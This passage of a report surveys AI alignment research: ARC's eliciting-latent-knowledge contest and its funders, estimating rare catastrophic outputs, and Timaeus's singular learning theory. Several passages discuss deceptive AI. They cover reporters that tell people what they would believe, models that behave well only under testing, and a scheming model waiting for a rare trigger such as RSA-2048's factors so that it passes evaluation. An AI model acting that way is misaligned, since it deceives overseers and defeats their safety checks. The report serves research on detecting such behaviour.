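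Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump suddenly between similar situations. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond, faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator's answers hardly change from one theft to the next, but the simulator's switch from "gone" to "still there" once the screen rises too quickly to be seen. The penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the natural one is the closeness of the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state, even though the new sentence describes a very different world. The translator's answers would then jump, and the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

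Other entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter could read, hoping the reporter would then lack the information it needs to imitate a person. ARC answered that working out what a person would believe sometimes takes less information than working out the truth.

ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries and found some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap may mean that ARC had already found most of the possible approaches, but it is only modest evidence of that, because entrants were asked to start from ARC's long write-up, which would push them towards the same ideas.

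The contest brought people to the problem. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, paid $72,000 for a retreat for the winners (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*). The research group EleutherAI took up the problem in its own project (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, was ARC's president by August 2025.

### From honest answers to explanations

In each counterexample, the strategy judges the reporter by some outward feature, such as its answers or how much it reads, and the breaker finds a dishonest reporter that shares this feature with the honest one. The two reporters differ in why they give their answers, so a method that could identify the reason for an output might be able to tell them apart.

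Developers might not need a reporter if they had an explanation of the predictor's ordinary predictions. The predictor normally forecasts an image of a diamond because the diamond is there, but if the camera has been hacked, it forecasts the same image for a different reason. Developers could check whether their explanation also covered a new prediction, and reject the plan if it didn't. People can't write such an explanation by hand for a network with billions of weights. They also can't judge one by whether it sounds right, because a human simulator is good at producing answers that sound right to people. The explanation therefore has to be a mathematical object that a computer can find and check.

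ARC moved in this direction with a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It called this open problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK. ARC now describes its work as a search for "formal mechanistic explanations" of what networks do, and considers this the most promising route to its original goal. The argument for the move is reasonable, but the move replaces one unsolved problem with another that may be just as hard.

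### Who paid

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022, slightly less than ARC paid out in prizes. In its two-sentence explanation, Open Philanthropy wrote that ARC was developing alignment strategies that "can be adopted by industry today" and can scale to future systems. In November it made a second grant, of $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022). This time it cited ARC's focus on techniques that "could be adopted in existing machine learning systems" and would also scale up.

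This describes ARC's aims accurately. ARC limited the extra computing power a solution could use so that companies could afford to adopt it. But ARC had no solution to ELK, and had itself found counterexamples to the strategies it published. Open Philanthropy was funding work towards a goal that it considered relevant to deep learning.

ARC had also received $1.25 million from the foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and had returned it by 2024, less legal and administrative expenses, according to its *Funding from FTX* (2022). ARC said at the time that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy made its second grant, also of $1.25 million, in the month of the collapse, but neither organisation has publicly connected that grant to the loss of the FTX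 money.

The largest known donor to ARC's general budget was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) included $2,179,000 for ARC.

Not all of this money paid for theory, because ARC also housed a team under Beth Barnes that tested what AI models could do. The team described itself as largely separate from the rest of ARC. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists the team's own, larger recommendation of $3,247,000. Around the end of that year the team, then called ARC Evals, left to become a separate nonprofit, now called METR. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists ARC and METR separately, with $197,000 for ARC and $204,000 for METR.

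| Donor | Date | Sum | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Foundation | 2022 | $1,250,000 | Returned, less expenses |
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 | Theory or evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1,250,000 | Theory or evaluations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2022 | $2,179,000 | Theory or evaluations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2023 | $3,247,000 | Evaluations only |
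| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $197,000 | ARC after the split |

The fund's figures are for recommended grants, and a few such grants are never made. Excluding the FTX money, at most about $3.9 million of the total could have gone to theory, and nobody has published how ARC divided the general support.

Open Philanthropy and ARC also had close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and its co-chief executive in 2022, sat on ARC's board during the contest. ARC disclosed this when it announced the first prizes, saying that his proposals would have earned $15,000 but that a board member couldn't accept a prize. Open Philanthropy's short descriptions of the two grants didn't mention the board seat or say whether Karnofsky took part in the decisions. He also advised ARC's evaluations team, ARC Evals, which disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic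 and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 2025 he was no longer on ARC's board.

As of 17 November 2025, Open Philanthropy publicly listed only its two 2022 grants to ARC. They total $1,515,000, about a tenth of what it gave MIRI, although ARC's work was much closer to what Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked for in 2016. The small sum may be weak evidence of the funder's opinion of the research, since ARC was a young organisation with other willing donors.

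## Heuristic explanations and estimates of rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, but it doesn't insist on proofs. A proof has to rule out every exception, which may be hopeless for a large network, though work on compact proofs takes this stricter route. A hunch comes with no rules for how much a new fact should change it. A heuristic explanation is a middle option, a formal argument that gives a definite estimate, which anyone can revise by pointing out something the argument missed. ARC has described this approach as combining formal verification with mechanistic interpretability.

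### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) bases heuristic arguments on the presumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone argues otherwise.

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and adding this up gives about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and so doubles the estimate. A prime n other than 3 also can't be a multiple of 3, which makes n + 2 more likely than usual to be a multiple of 3 and cuts the estimate by a quarter.

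| What the estimate allows for | Twin primes below a million |
|---|---|
| Independence only | about 6,250 |
| Both numbers are odd | about 12,500 |
| Neither is a multiple of 3 | about 9,400 |
| Neither is a multiple of 5 | about 8,800 |
| The same for every other prime | about 8,250 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, yet the final estimate is within 1% of the true count. The estimate in the second row is less accurate than the one in the first, even though the argument behind it is correct. Someone could therefore push an estimate up or down by choosing which correlations to mention.

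This is close to the problem Christiano and colleagues left open. They wanted a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate, accepting sound uses of the presumption of independence but not spurious ones. They listed properties it should have and found that no existing candidate had them all. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), added the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator that can predict that its answers are usually 10% too low should already have raised them.

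### Counting surprise

ARC also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and it proposes "surprise accounting". This measures surprise in bits, with k bits being the surprise of seeing k fair coins all land heads. An explanation's score is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one accepts the explanation, and a lower score is better.

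For example, a small circuit takes four on-off inputs and gives "on" for all 16 combinations. If each output were a coin flip, that would be 16 bits of surprise. Someone then notices that the last gate gives "on" whenever either of two wires is on, and that the second wire is the reverse of the first. The output therefore has to be "on", and no surprise remains in it. But the wiring is itself a small coincidence. If the second wire could have come from any of eight places, with or without a reversing gate, there were 16 possibilities, so specifying the actual one takes 4 bits. The total has fallen from 16 bits to 4. Listing all 16 outputs would also leave nothing unexplained, but the list takes 16 bits, so the total would not fall.

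### A catastrophe with three conditions

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how such an explanation could be useful. Suppose the payments system described earlier empties the company's accounts only if three conditions hold in the same request, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once, or about 32,000 years at a million runs a second.

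If the testers know about the three conditions, they can estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results. ARC estimates that this would take roughly three million runs in total. That is the bare minimum, since a one-in-a-million condition occurs only once on average in a million runs, and 37% of the time it doesn't occur at all. Ten million runs for each condition would give about ten examples of each and a much steadier estimate.

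Now suppose that one request in ten million arrives without a date, and that a missing date triggers all three conditions at once. Each condition still occurs in about one request in a million, so the separate tests look the same as before. But the probability of catastrophe is now about 10⁻⁷, 100 billion times the estimate. Ten million ordinary tests of the whole system would probably have found it. To correct the estimate, the explanation has to include the missing date so that the estimator can add the probability of that event.

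A scheming system is an extreme case of this, because its parts together produce a result that looks unlikely when one examines each part separately. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into "pieces that can't conspire against you". He adds that looking at one neuron at a time would fail, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact.

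### Rare tokens in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a language model would rank a given token first as the next one, when this happens very rarely. The tests used three models, with one, two and four layers, and random text from eight sources, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and jumbled Spanish. For each model and source, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

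They compared two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, tests them far more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for the oversampling. If testers make an input 1,000 times as common as it naturally is, each hit counts as only a thousandth of one. One version adjusted the odds of each input token separately, while another changed the text one token at a time and so could find tokens that mattered in combination.

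Activation extrapolation records the numbers inside the network ("activations") on ordinary inputs and estimates how often such numbers would produce the target token. It doesn't look for inputs that trigger the token. The main version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce a token that never appeared in a real run.

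Both versions of importance sampling beat the pairing method, which beat a simpler method based on a bell curve. The separate-token version did better on the smaller models and the combination version on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in activation extrapolation, even though it had done worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling gives a useful estimate only if it finds a triggering input, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input for a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated chance of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the existing practice of finding bad inputs and training on them, while activation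 extrapolation might offer something new. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy asked for follow-up work on this experiment and was also more interested in better activation extrapolation than in better sampling.

The result also depended on how the methods were scored. Wu and Hilton's score becomes infinite when a method estimates a probability of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) rescored the methods on the same models with a measure that allows zeros. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. The parts that the pairing method treats as independent are only uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

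Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works inside the network and reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, refills the population with variations on the survivors, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method outperformed all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, the pairing method did better because it errs on the high side. The new method also has the independence problem, because it generates its variations from a distribution that treats the activations' coordinates as independent, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates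 to that distribution.

Both experiments measured the chance of a single token on artificial text, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions. Other researchers have begun to study whole answers. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common, then corrected for the change. This method needed far fewer samples than ordinary testing. It is a better form of importance sampling, but the model still has to produce the harmful answer during sampling.

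### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set itself the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can, by reasoning from the network's structure (mechanistic estimation). In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the "matching sampling principle" as the theoretical statement of ARC's hopes for the subject.

The principle is a conjecture about every network design M. It holds that for each design there is an estimator G, and that for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε greater than zero, G must then meet these conditions:

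1. G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² ordinary runs of the network.
2. Mean over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean over x of Mθ(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × mean over c of [variance over x of Mθ(c, x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here Mθ is the network with its weights filled in, and its input has two parts, c and x. For each c, the estimator must estimate the average output over random values of x. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most a ten-thousandth of the output's variance. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random values of x would give the same squared error on average. ARC added c to the statement because in an earlier version π could simply contain the answer. When c is drawn at random from a huge number of possibilities, π is too short to contain all the answers.

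ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. Without a reason for the pattern to continue, a mechanistic estimator would keep 0 as its estimate for the untested inputs, giving an overall average of 100/2ⁿ. This is sensible for a network that may behave well only during testing, though it seems perverse for one that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

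ARC defends the principle by arguing that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 on-off inputs looks as if it should give "on" half the time, but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs, in which case an explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give "on". The explanation then only has to list the ten inputs, and the estimator can try every combination.

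Matching sampling is a very weak requirement for rare events. The post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, always guessing zero gives a smaller squared error than sampling a quadrillion times, even though the guess uses no information about the network. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks. The principle doesn't guarantee this, although the safety argument depends on it.

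### Results on random networks and random products

ARC began with random half-spaces. The problem is to estimate how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane in a set of random planes through its centre. For two planes, the presumption of independence gives a quarter. That is right if the chosen sides face at right angles to each other, but if they face only 60 degrees apart, the answer is a third. With many planes in high dimensions, there are too many of these overlaps to track exactly. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and keeps only a simple polynomial approximation of the result so far. In 2025, ARC reported that the method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

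The condition for lying on every chosen side is a product of yes-or-no factors. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC applied related methods to other problems of this form, including random logic puzzles (#3-SAT) and the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries.

For random networks, ARC uses "cumulant propagation". Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the higher ones describe how far the shape departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any inputs.

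In a tiny example network, two inputs follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The next neuron takes the difference between these two outputs, which has mean 0 and variance 0.68, and again replaces negative values with zero. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be about 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time and so isn't bell-shaped. Higher cumulants help correct this kind of error. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many values, which makes the bell curve a better first guess.

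In 2025 ARC had experiments and a proof sketch for this method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains the theorem (an MLP is a plain layered network like the one above). The theorem covers the average over random weights as the width grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network, especially a trained one. Parulekar and Liu note that the method can also beat sampling on some rare events in these random networks.

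ARC then invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest run with the company AIcrowd, with a warm-up round followed by rounds worth at least $100,000 in total. Entrants estimate the average output of random networks. The networks have eight layers of 256 neurons, according to *ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 post by a mathematician whom ARC had turned down for a training programme. The contest tests whether the methods work at ordinary widths, which a theorem about infinite width can't show.

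Trained networks are harder to analyze. ARC has studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training sets only the last layer of weights. Cumulant propagation may fail on this network because the higher cumulants it ignores can be the largest. By late 2025, ARC had made what it called substantial progress but had no full solution.

### Estimating harm during training

Winer's 2026 account describes how this work might lead to a safe AI system. Developers would watch the network as it trains and record each new piece of structure as it forms. They would turn these records into an explanation and use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, without needing to see an example of one. They would then adjust the network to lower that estimate.

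ARC wants to watch training because a finished network may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide its workings that well, inspecting them after training would be hopeless, but an observer who saw each piece form might still understand them. Winer also hopes that, by following training, the estimator would incorporate every fact the model learns, so that a plan relying on science unknown to people would still raise the estimate. That would address the transistor example, a counterexample to one of ARC's earlier strategies for eliciting latent knowledge.

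Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and feeding it to an estimator. He writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data or on defining what counts as a good outcome. He can't say how ARC would detect a model that gets a good result for the wrong reason, such as a hacked camera, and ARC's work on this problem is mostly on hold.

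ARC would allow ordinary sampling of inputs from real data, because the world hasn't been shaped to fool people, as the model may have been by training. *ARC's research agenda* objects that AI systems now produce a growing share of those inputs. The worry is reasonable, particularly where one AI system takes instructions from another. Winer's footnote about deliberately poisoned data addresses only part of it.

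| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks | Theorem, on average over random weights and in the limit of infinite width, with supporting experiments |
| Mechanistic methods match sampling on random half-spaces | ARC reports success in theory and in practice |
| The same for networks with a trained last layer | Partial progress |
| Estimates for rare tokens beat ordinary sampling | Experiments on trained language models with one to four layers, without guarantees |
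| The matching sampling principle holds for every network design | Conjecture, with "mechanistic" undefined |
| Finding an explanation costs about as much as training the network | Conjecture |
| Lowering the estimate makes a powerful model safe | Hope, untested |

### Objections and replies

None of these results explains a trained frontier model. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano conceded that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and said that success on AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claimed to have calculated the exact accuracy of a 432-weight AlgZoo network from its weights, but the code was private, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

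Christiano answers the objection by arguing that neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. When a simulation or a pattern in the primes surprises mathematicians and physicists, they nearly always explain it eventually. He thinks networks very likely have explanations too, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. The history of mathematics is weaker evidence than it may seem, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they have some hope of solving.

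Another objection is that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC accepts this, but it intends a computer to read the explanation. It says that even if finding one took as long as training the network, doubling the time would be worth it to avoid catastrophe. The estimator wouldn't check the explanation for errors, because ARC expects a theorem to guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness in training. People would therefore have to rely entirely on that theorem, and so far ARC has one only for untrained networks.

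David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until early 2025, made a more detailed critique in a series of posts that ARC recommends. According to *ARC's research agenda*, he puts the chance of the full plan working at close to zero. He objects partly that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Searching for explanations could waste effort on such facts, or stop too early and miss something dangerous. A commenter defending the agenda under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* replied that training faces the same choice between memorising facts and finding a rule behind them, and somehow manages it. This comparison makes success more plausible but doesn't show how to achieve it.

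Matolcsi also argued that a scheming model could wait for a signal so rare that even a perfect estimate of its failure rate would make it look safe. For example, it might act only on seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Random inputs would almost never contain the factors, but they could appear in the real world one day. By the same second-hand account, ARC's researchers accept that the obstacles are real and disagree only about whether anyone can overcome them.

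### Christiano's return

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano planned to spend most of the next six months on the search for mechanistic explanations, while still advising governments and AI developers. ARC expected to grow quickly and was hiring a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research with language models.

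Christiano presents the work as a backup to existing safety methods, which he guesses have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks ARC's approach is the most promising single alternative and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He expects ARC's next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. These are his personal estimates, and he was also recruiting for the project, though 10% is a modest figure to give potential recruits. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

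## Singular learning theory and the funding of Timaeus

Like ARC, Timaeus wants to watch a network while it trains. Jesse Hoogland founded the nonprofit research group, which launched in October 2023 and works closely with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus takes its mathematics from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. The theory is meant to predict which solution a model will tend to learn when several fit the data equally well.

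### Why counting weights fails

Classical statistics assumes that models are "regular". In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues define a model as regular if two different settings of its weights never give the same predictions and the data can detect a small change to the weights in any direction. With enough data, the good settings of a regular model cluster closely around a single best one, in a bell-shaped distribution. Statisticians can measure the complexity of such a model by counting its weights.

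The invoice network breaks both rules, because every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the old records perfectly. These pairs form a line, and more data of the same kind won't narrow it to a single pair. A model like this is called singular. Networks with several layers are singular in many more ways. For example, if one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, swapping the two weights doesn't change the result.

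### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner. It begins with a "prior", a spread of probability over all the weight settings, and moves probability towards the settings that predict the data well. How much probability ends up around a solution depends on how well the solution fits, and also on how many of its neighbours fit almost as well. For the neighbourhood of a solution w\*, the formula is

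F ≈ n L(w\*) + λ log n

- n is the number of training examples, and log is the natural logarithm.
- L(w\*) is the average loss (error) on those examples when the weights are set to w\*.
- λ is the learning coefficient, which measures the effective complexity of the solution.
- F is the free energy, defined as −log ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior and the integral covers all the weights w in the neighbourhood. A lower free energy means more probability.

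The terms left out grow far more slowly than log n.

The definition of λ uses the volume V(ε) of the settings near w\* whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. If λ is small, V(ε) stays relatively large even when ε is small, so the solution is flat and easy to specify. Lau and colleagues describe λ informally as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an error that is already small.

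Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight w, that its best setting is w = 0, and that the excess loss is w² in one case and w⁴ in the other. The excess loss stays below ε for weights between −ε^½ and ε^½ in the first case and between −ε^¼ and ε^¼ in the second.

| Excess loss | Weights with excess loss below 0.0001 | λ | λ log n for a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −0.01 to 0.01 | 1/2 | about 6.9 |
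| w⁴ | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1/4 | about 3.5 |

If both solutions fit equally well and the prior treats them alike, a Bayesian learner with a million examples gives the flatter solution about 32 times the probability of the sharper one. This preference is easily reversed, because the sharper solution becomes more probable if its average loss is lower by more than about 3.5 millionths.

In a regular model with d weights, λ is always d/2. If the same were true of a network with a billion weights and a million training examples, its complexity term would be about 6.9 billion, which would outweigh any improvement in fit, so we shouldn't expect the network to learn anything useful. In a singular model, λ can be far smaller. The invoice network has two weights, so d/2 would be 1. Its true λ is 1/2, because the settings that nearly fit the old records form a thin strip along the line, and only the strip's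 width shrinks with ε.

### How this becomes a claim about training

The balance between fit and complexity changes as data accumulates. Suppose a simple solution has coefficient 1/4 and a complicated one has coefficient 1/2, but the complicated one's average loss is lower by 0.001. With 1,000 examples, the complicated solution's advantage in fit is 1 in the formula and its extra penalty for complexity is about 1.7, so the simple solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the penalty is only 2.3, so the complicated solution is more probable, by odds of over 2,000 to 1. The switch, which physicists would call a phase transition, comes at about 1,900 examples.

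Developmental interpretability, which Murfet first proposed, extends the idea to the training of neural networks. The hypothesis is that networks build much of their internal structure in stages, as they replace simple, inaccurate solutions with complicated, accurate ones. Researchers estimate λ on copies of the network saved during training ("checkpoints"), find the points where it changes, and look inside the network for structure that formed at those points. Timaeus hoped that this would lead to tests that detect dangerous capabilities or values as they develop.

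Watanabe's formula describes what a Bayesian learner believes after n examples. Applying it to training steps is an analogy, since a network won't necessarily go through the same changes as it trains. When Timaeus launched, it said the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody could yet say how common phase transitions are in training, or whether they are a good target for alignment work.

### Measuring the coefficient

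Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. A program starts at the trained weights w\* and wanders around them at random. At each step it moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w\*, and adds noise. The estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at w\*)

If the loss hardly rises as the weights move around, the solution is flat and the estimate is low. In the one-weight examples, n / log n is about 72,400 for a million data points. An ideal sampler, with no pull towards w\*, would find an average excess loss of about 0.0000069 for w² and 0.0000035 for w⁴. Multiplying these by 72,400 gives back 1/2 and 1/4.

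Researchers call the estimate the local learning coefficient because it covers only the neighbourhood of one solution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening the neighbourhood can lower the true coefficient but never raise it, because the flattest point inside determines the value.

Lau and colleagues first tested the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. A single layer could do anything such a network does, but the network's weights have complicated symmetries, and mathematicians have worked out its true learning coefficient. The estimates matched the known values in networks with up to 100 million weights. This is good evidence that the calculation works at large scale, but these networks are much simpler than anything developers would use.

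Lau and colleagues then tried ResNet18, a well-known image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which makes each training step continue partly in the direction of the last) all led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. The training error usually fell to zero whatever the settings, so it couldn't have revealed the difference. Nobody knows the true coefficients here, and the researchers relied only on comparisons between versions of the same network.

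### Stages in small transformers

The earliest evidence for stages in training came from a toy model of "superposition", in which a tiny network has to store more features than it has dimensions. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues worked out some of the model's possible solutions and the transitions between them. During training, the loss fell in steps while the local learning coefficient rose.

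Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were a harder test. Hoogland and colleagues trained one with 3 million weights on text and another with 50,000 weights on linear regression problems (fitting a straight-line rule to a few examples). They tracked the coefficient during training and found stages in both networks that the loss alone didn't show clearly. In some stages the coefficient fell substantially while the loss barely moved, which Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* takes as a sign that the network had changed how it computed its answers.

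The stages weren't always sudden. The first proposal for the research, in 2023, said there were reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process". Four months after its launch, Timaeus wrote that the transitions in transformers were consistent with the theory but not necessarily fast measured in training steps, and began to call them "developmental stages". It no longer predicted that all structure would form this way, only enough of the important structure to make the approach worthwhile. That is a reasonable response to the data, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because a sudden jump is easy to recognise, while almost any training run has periods that look different from others.

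Two further projects in 2024 studied what happens during these stages. In one, George Wang and colleagues let the weights vary in only one part of a network, or measured the loss on only one kind of text. They applied this to the attention heads (parts that move information from one place in the text to another) of a transformer with 3 million weights. The heads became less alike over training as they took on different roles, and some of those that continue repeated patterns had become partly specialised in computer code.

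In the other, Liam Carroll and colleagues returned to small transformers that solve regression problems. During training, these networks traded off a simple, general method with higher error against a more complicated one suited to their training data. This is the closest match to the free-energy example above, because the theory specifies which quantities are traded off, though the network is small and the problem is artificial.

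### Larger models, and an independent test

In mid-2024 Timaeus had only limited experience with models of hundreds of millions of weights. Around the start of 2025 it reported that it had solved the engineering problems of estimating the coefficient in models with billions. Researchers have since applied the coefficient and related methods to models with up to 6.9 billion weights from the Pythia family, which are open language models released with their training checkpoints, and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, according to Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. (A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training.)

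Ji and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, noticed that nobody had checked these large-scale estimates against a mechanism identified by other means, so they ran that check. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, chooses the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They switched off or altered each of its 144 components in turn and found 26 that together account for most of its performance on this task. Then they asked whether the components that matter most to the answer also have the highest learning coefficients.

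On the bracket strings, the two rankings agreed fairly well at the end of training, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), but on brackets in natural text the correlation was 0.16. The weaker match is unsurprising because Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit on natural text, but a safety test would have to work on natural text.

They also compared changes over all 154 checkpoints, using a simpler measure of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. When this curvature changed for a component, the component's importance tended to change as well, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Comparing one component's curvature with the typical importance of all components gave almost the same figure, 0.50.

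At this scale, the standard sampler with its usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained model. Pulling the weights back hard enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the pull. Ji and colleagues instead restricted their samples to weights that preserved the predictions. There the loss was almost exactly quadratic, like w² in the example, and at one typical setting only about 0.03% of the estimate came from anything beyond ordinary curvature. The estimate also kept growing as they made the sampling stricter, although in theory it should settle at λ.

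This is awkward for singular learning theory, because statisticians could measure curvature long before Watanabe. The theory's distinctive prediction is that flat, w⁴-like directions matter, and they hardly mattered in this test. The standard sampler did pick up the model's growing ability to track its last unclosed bracket, which did not show up in the careful measurements. The sampler may therefore be useful even if it doesn't measure the coefficient in the theorem. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task, and the model predicted the right closing bracket only about 60% of the time, so other models may behave differently.

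Other researchers had already reported trouble with the sampler. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler's settings needed tuning to keep the numbers stable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees the sampler will converge, and that convergence is hard to check when the right answer is unknown. Timaeus argues that the estimates are accurate where the answer is known and elsewhere reveal changes that other measurements miss. This supports using the estimates to compare checkpoints of one network, but not treating a single estimate as that network's true complexity.

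### Bayesian learners and gradient descent

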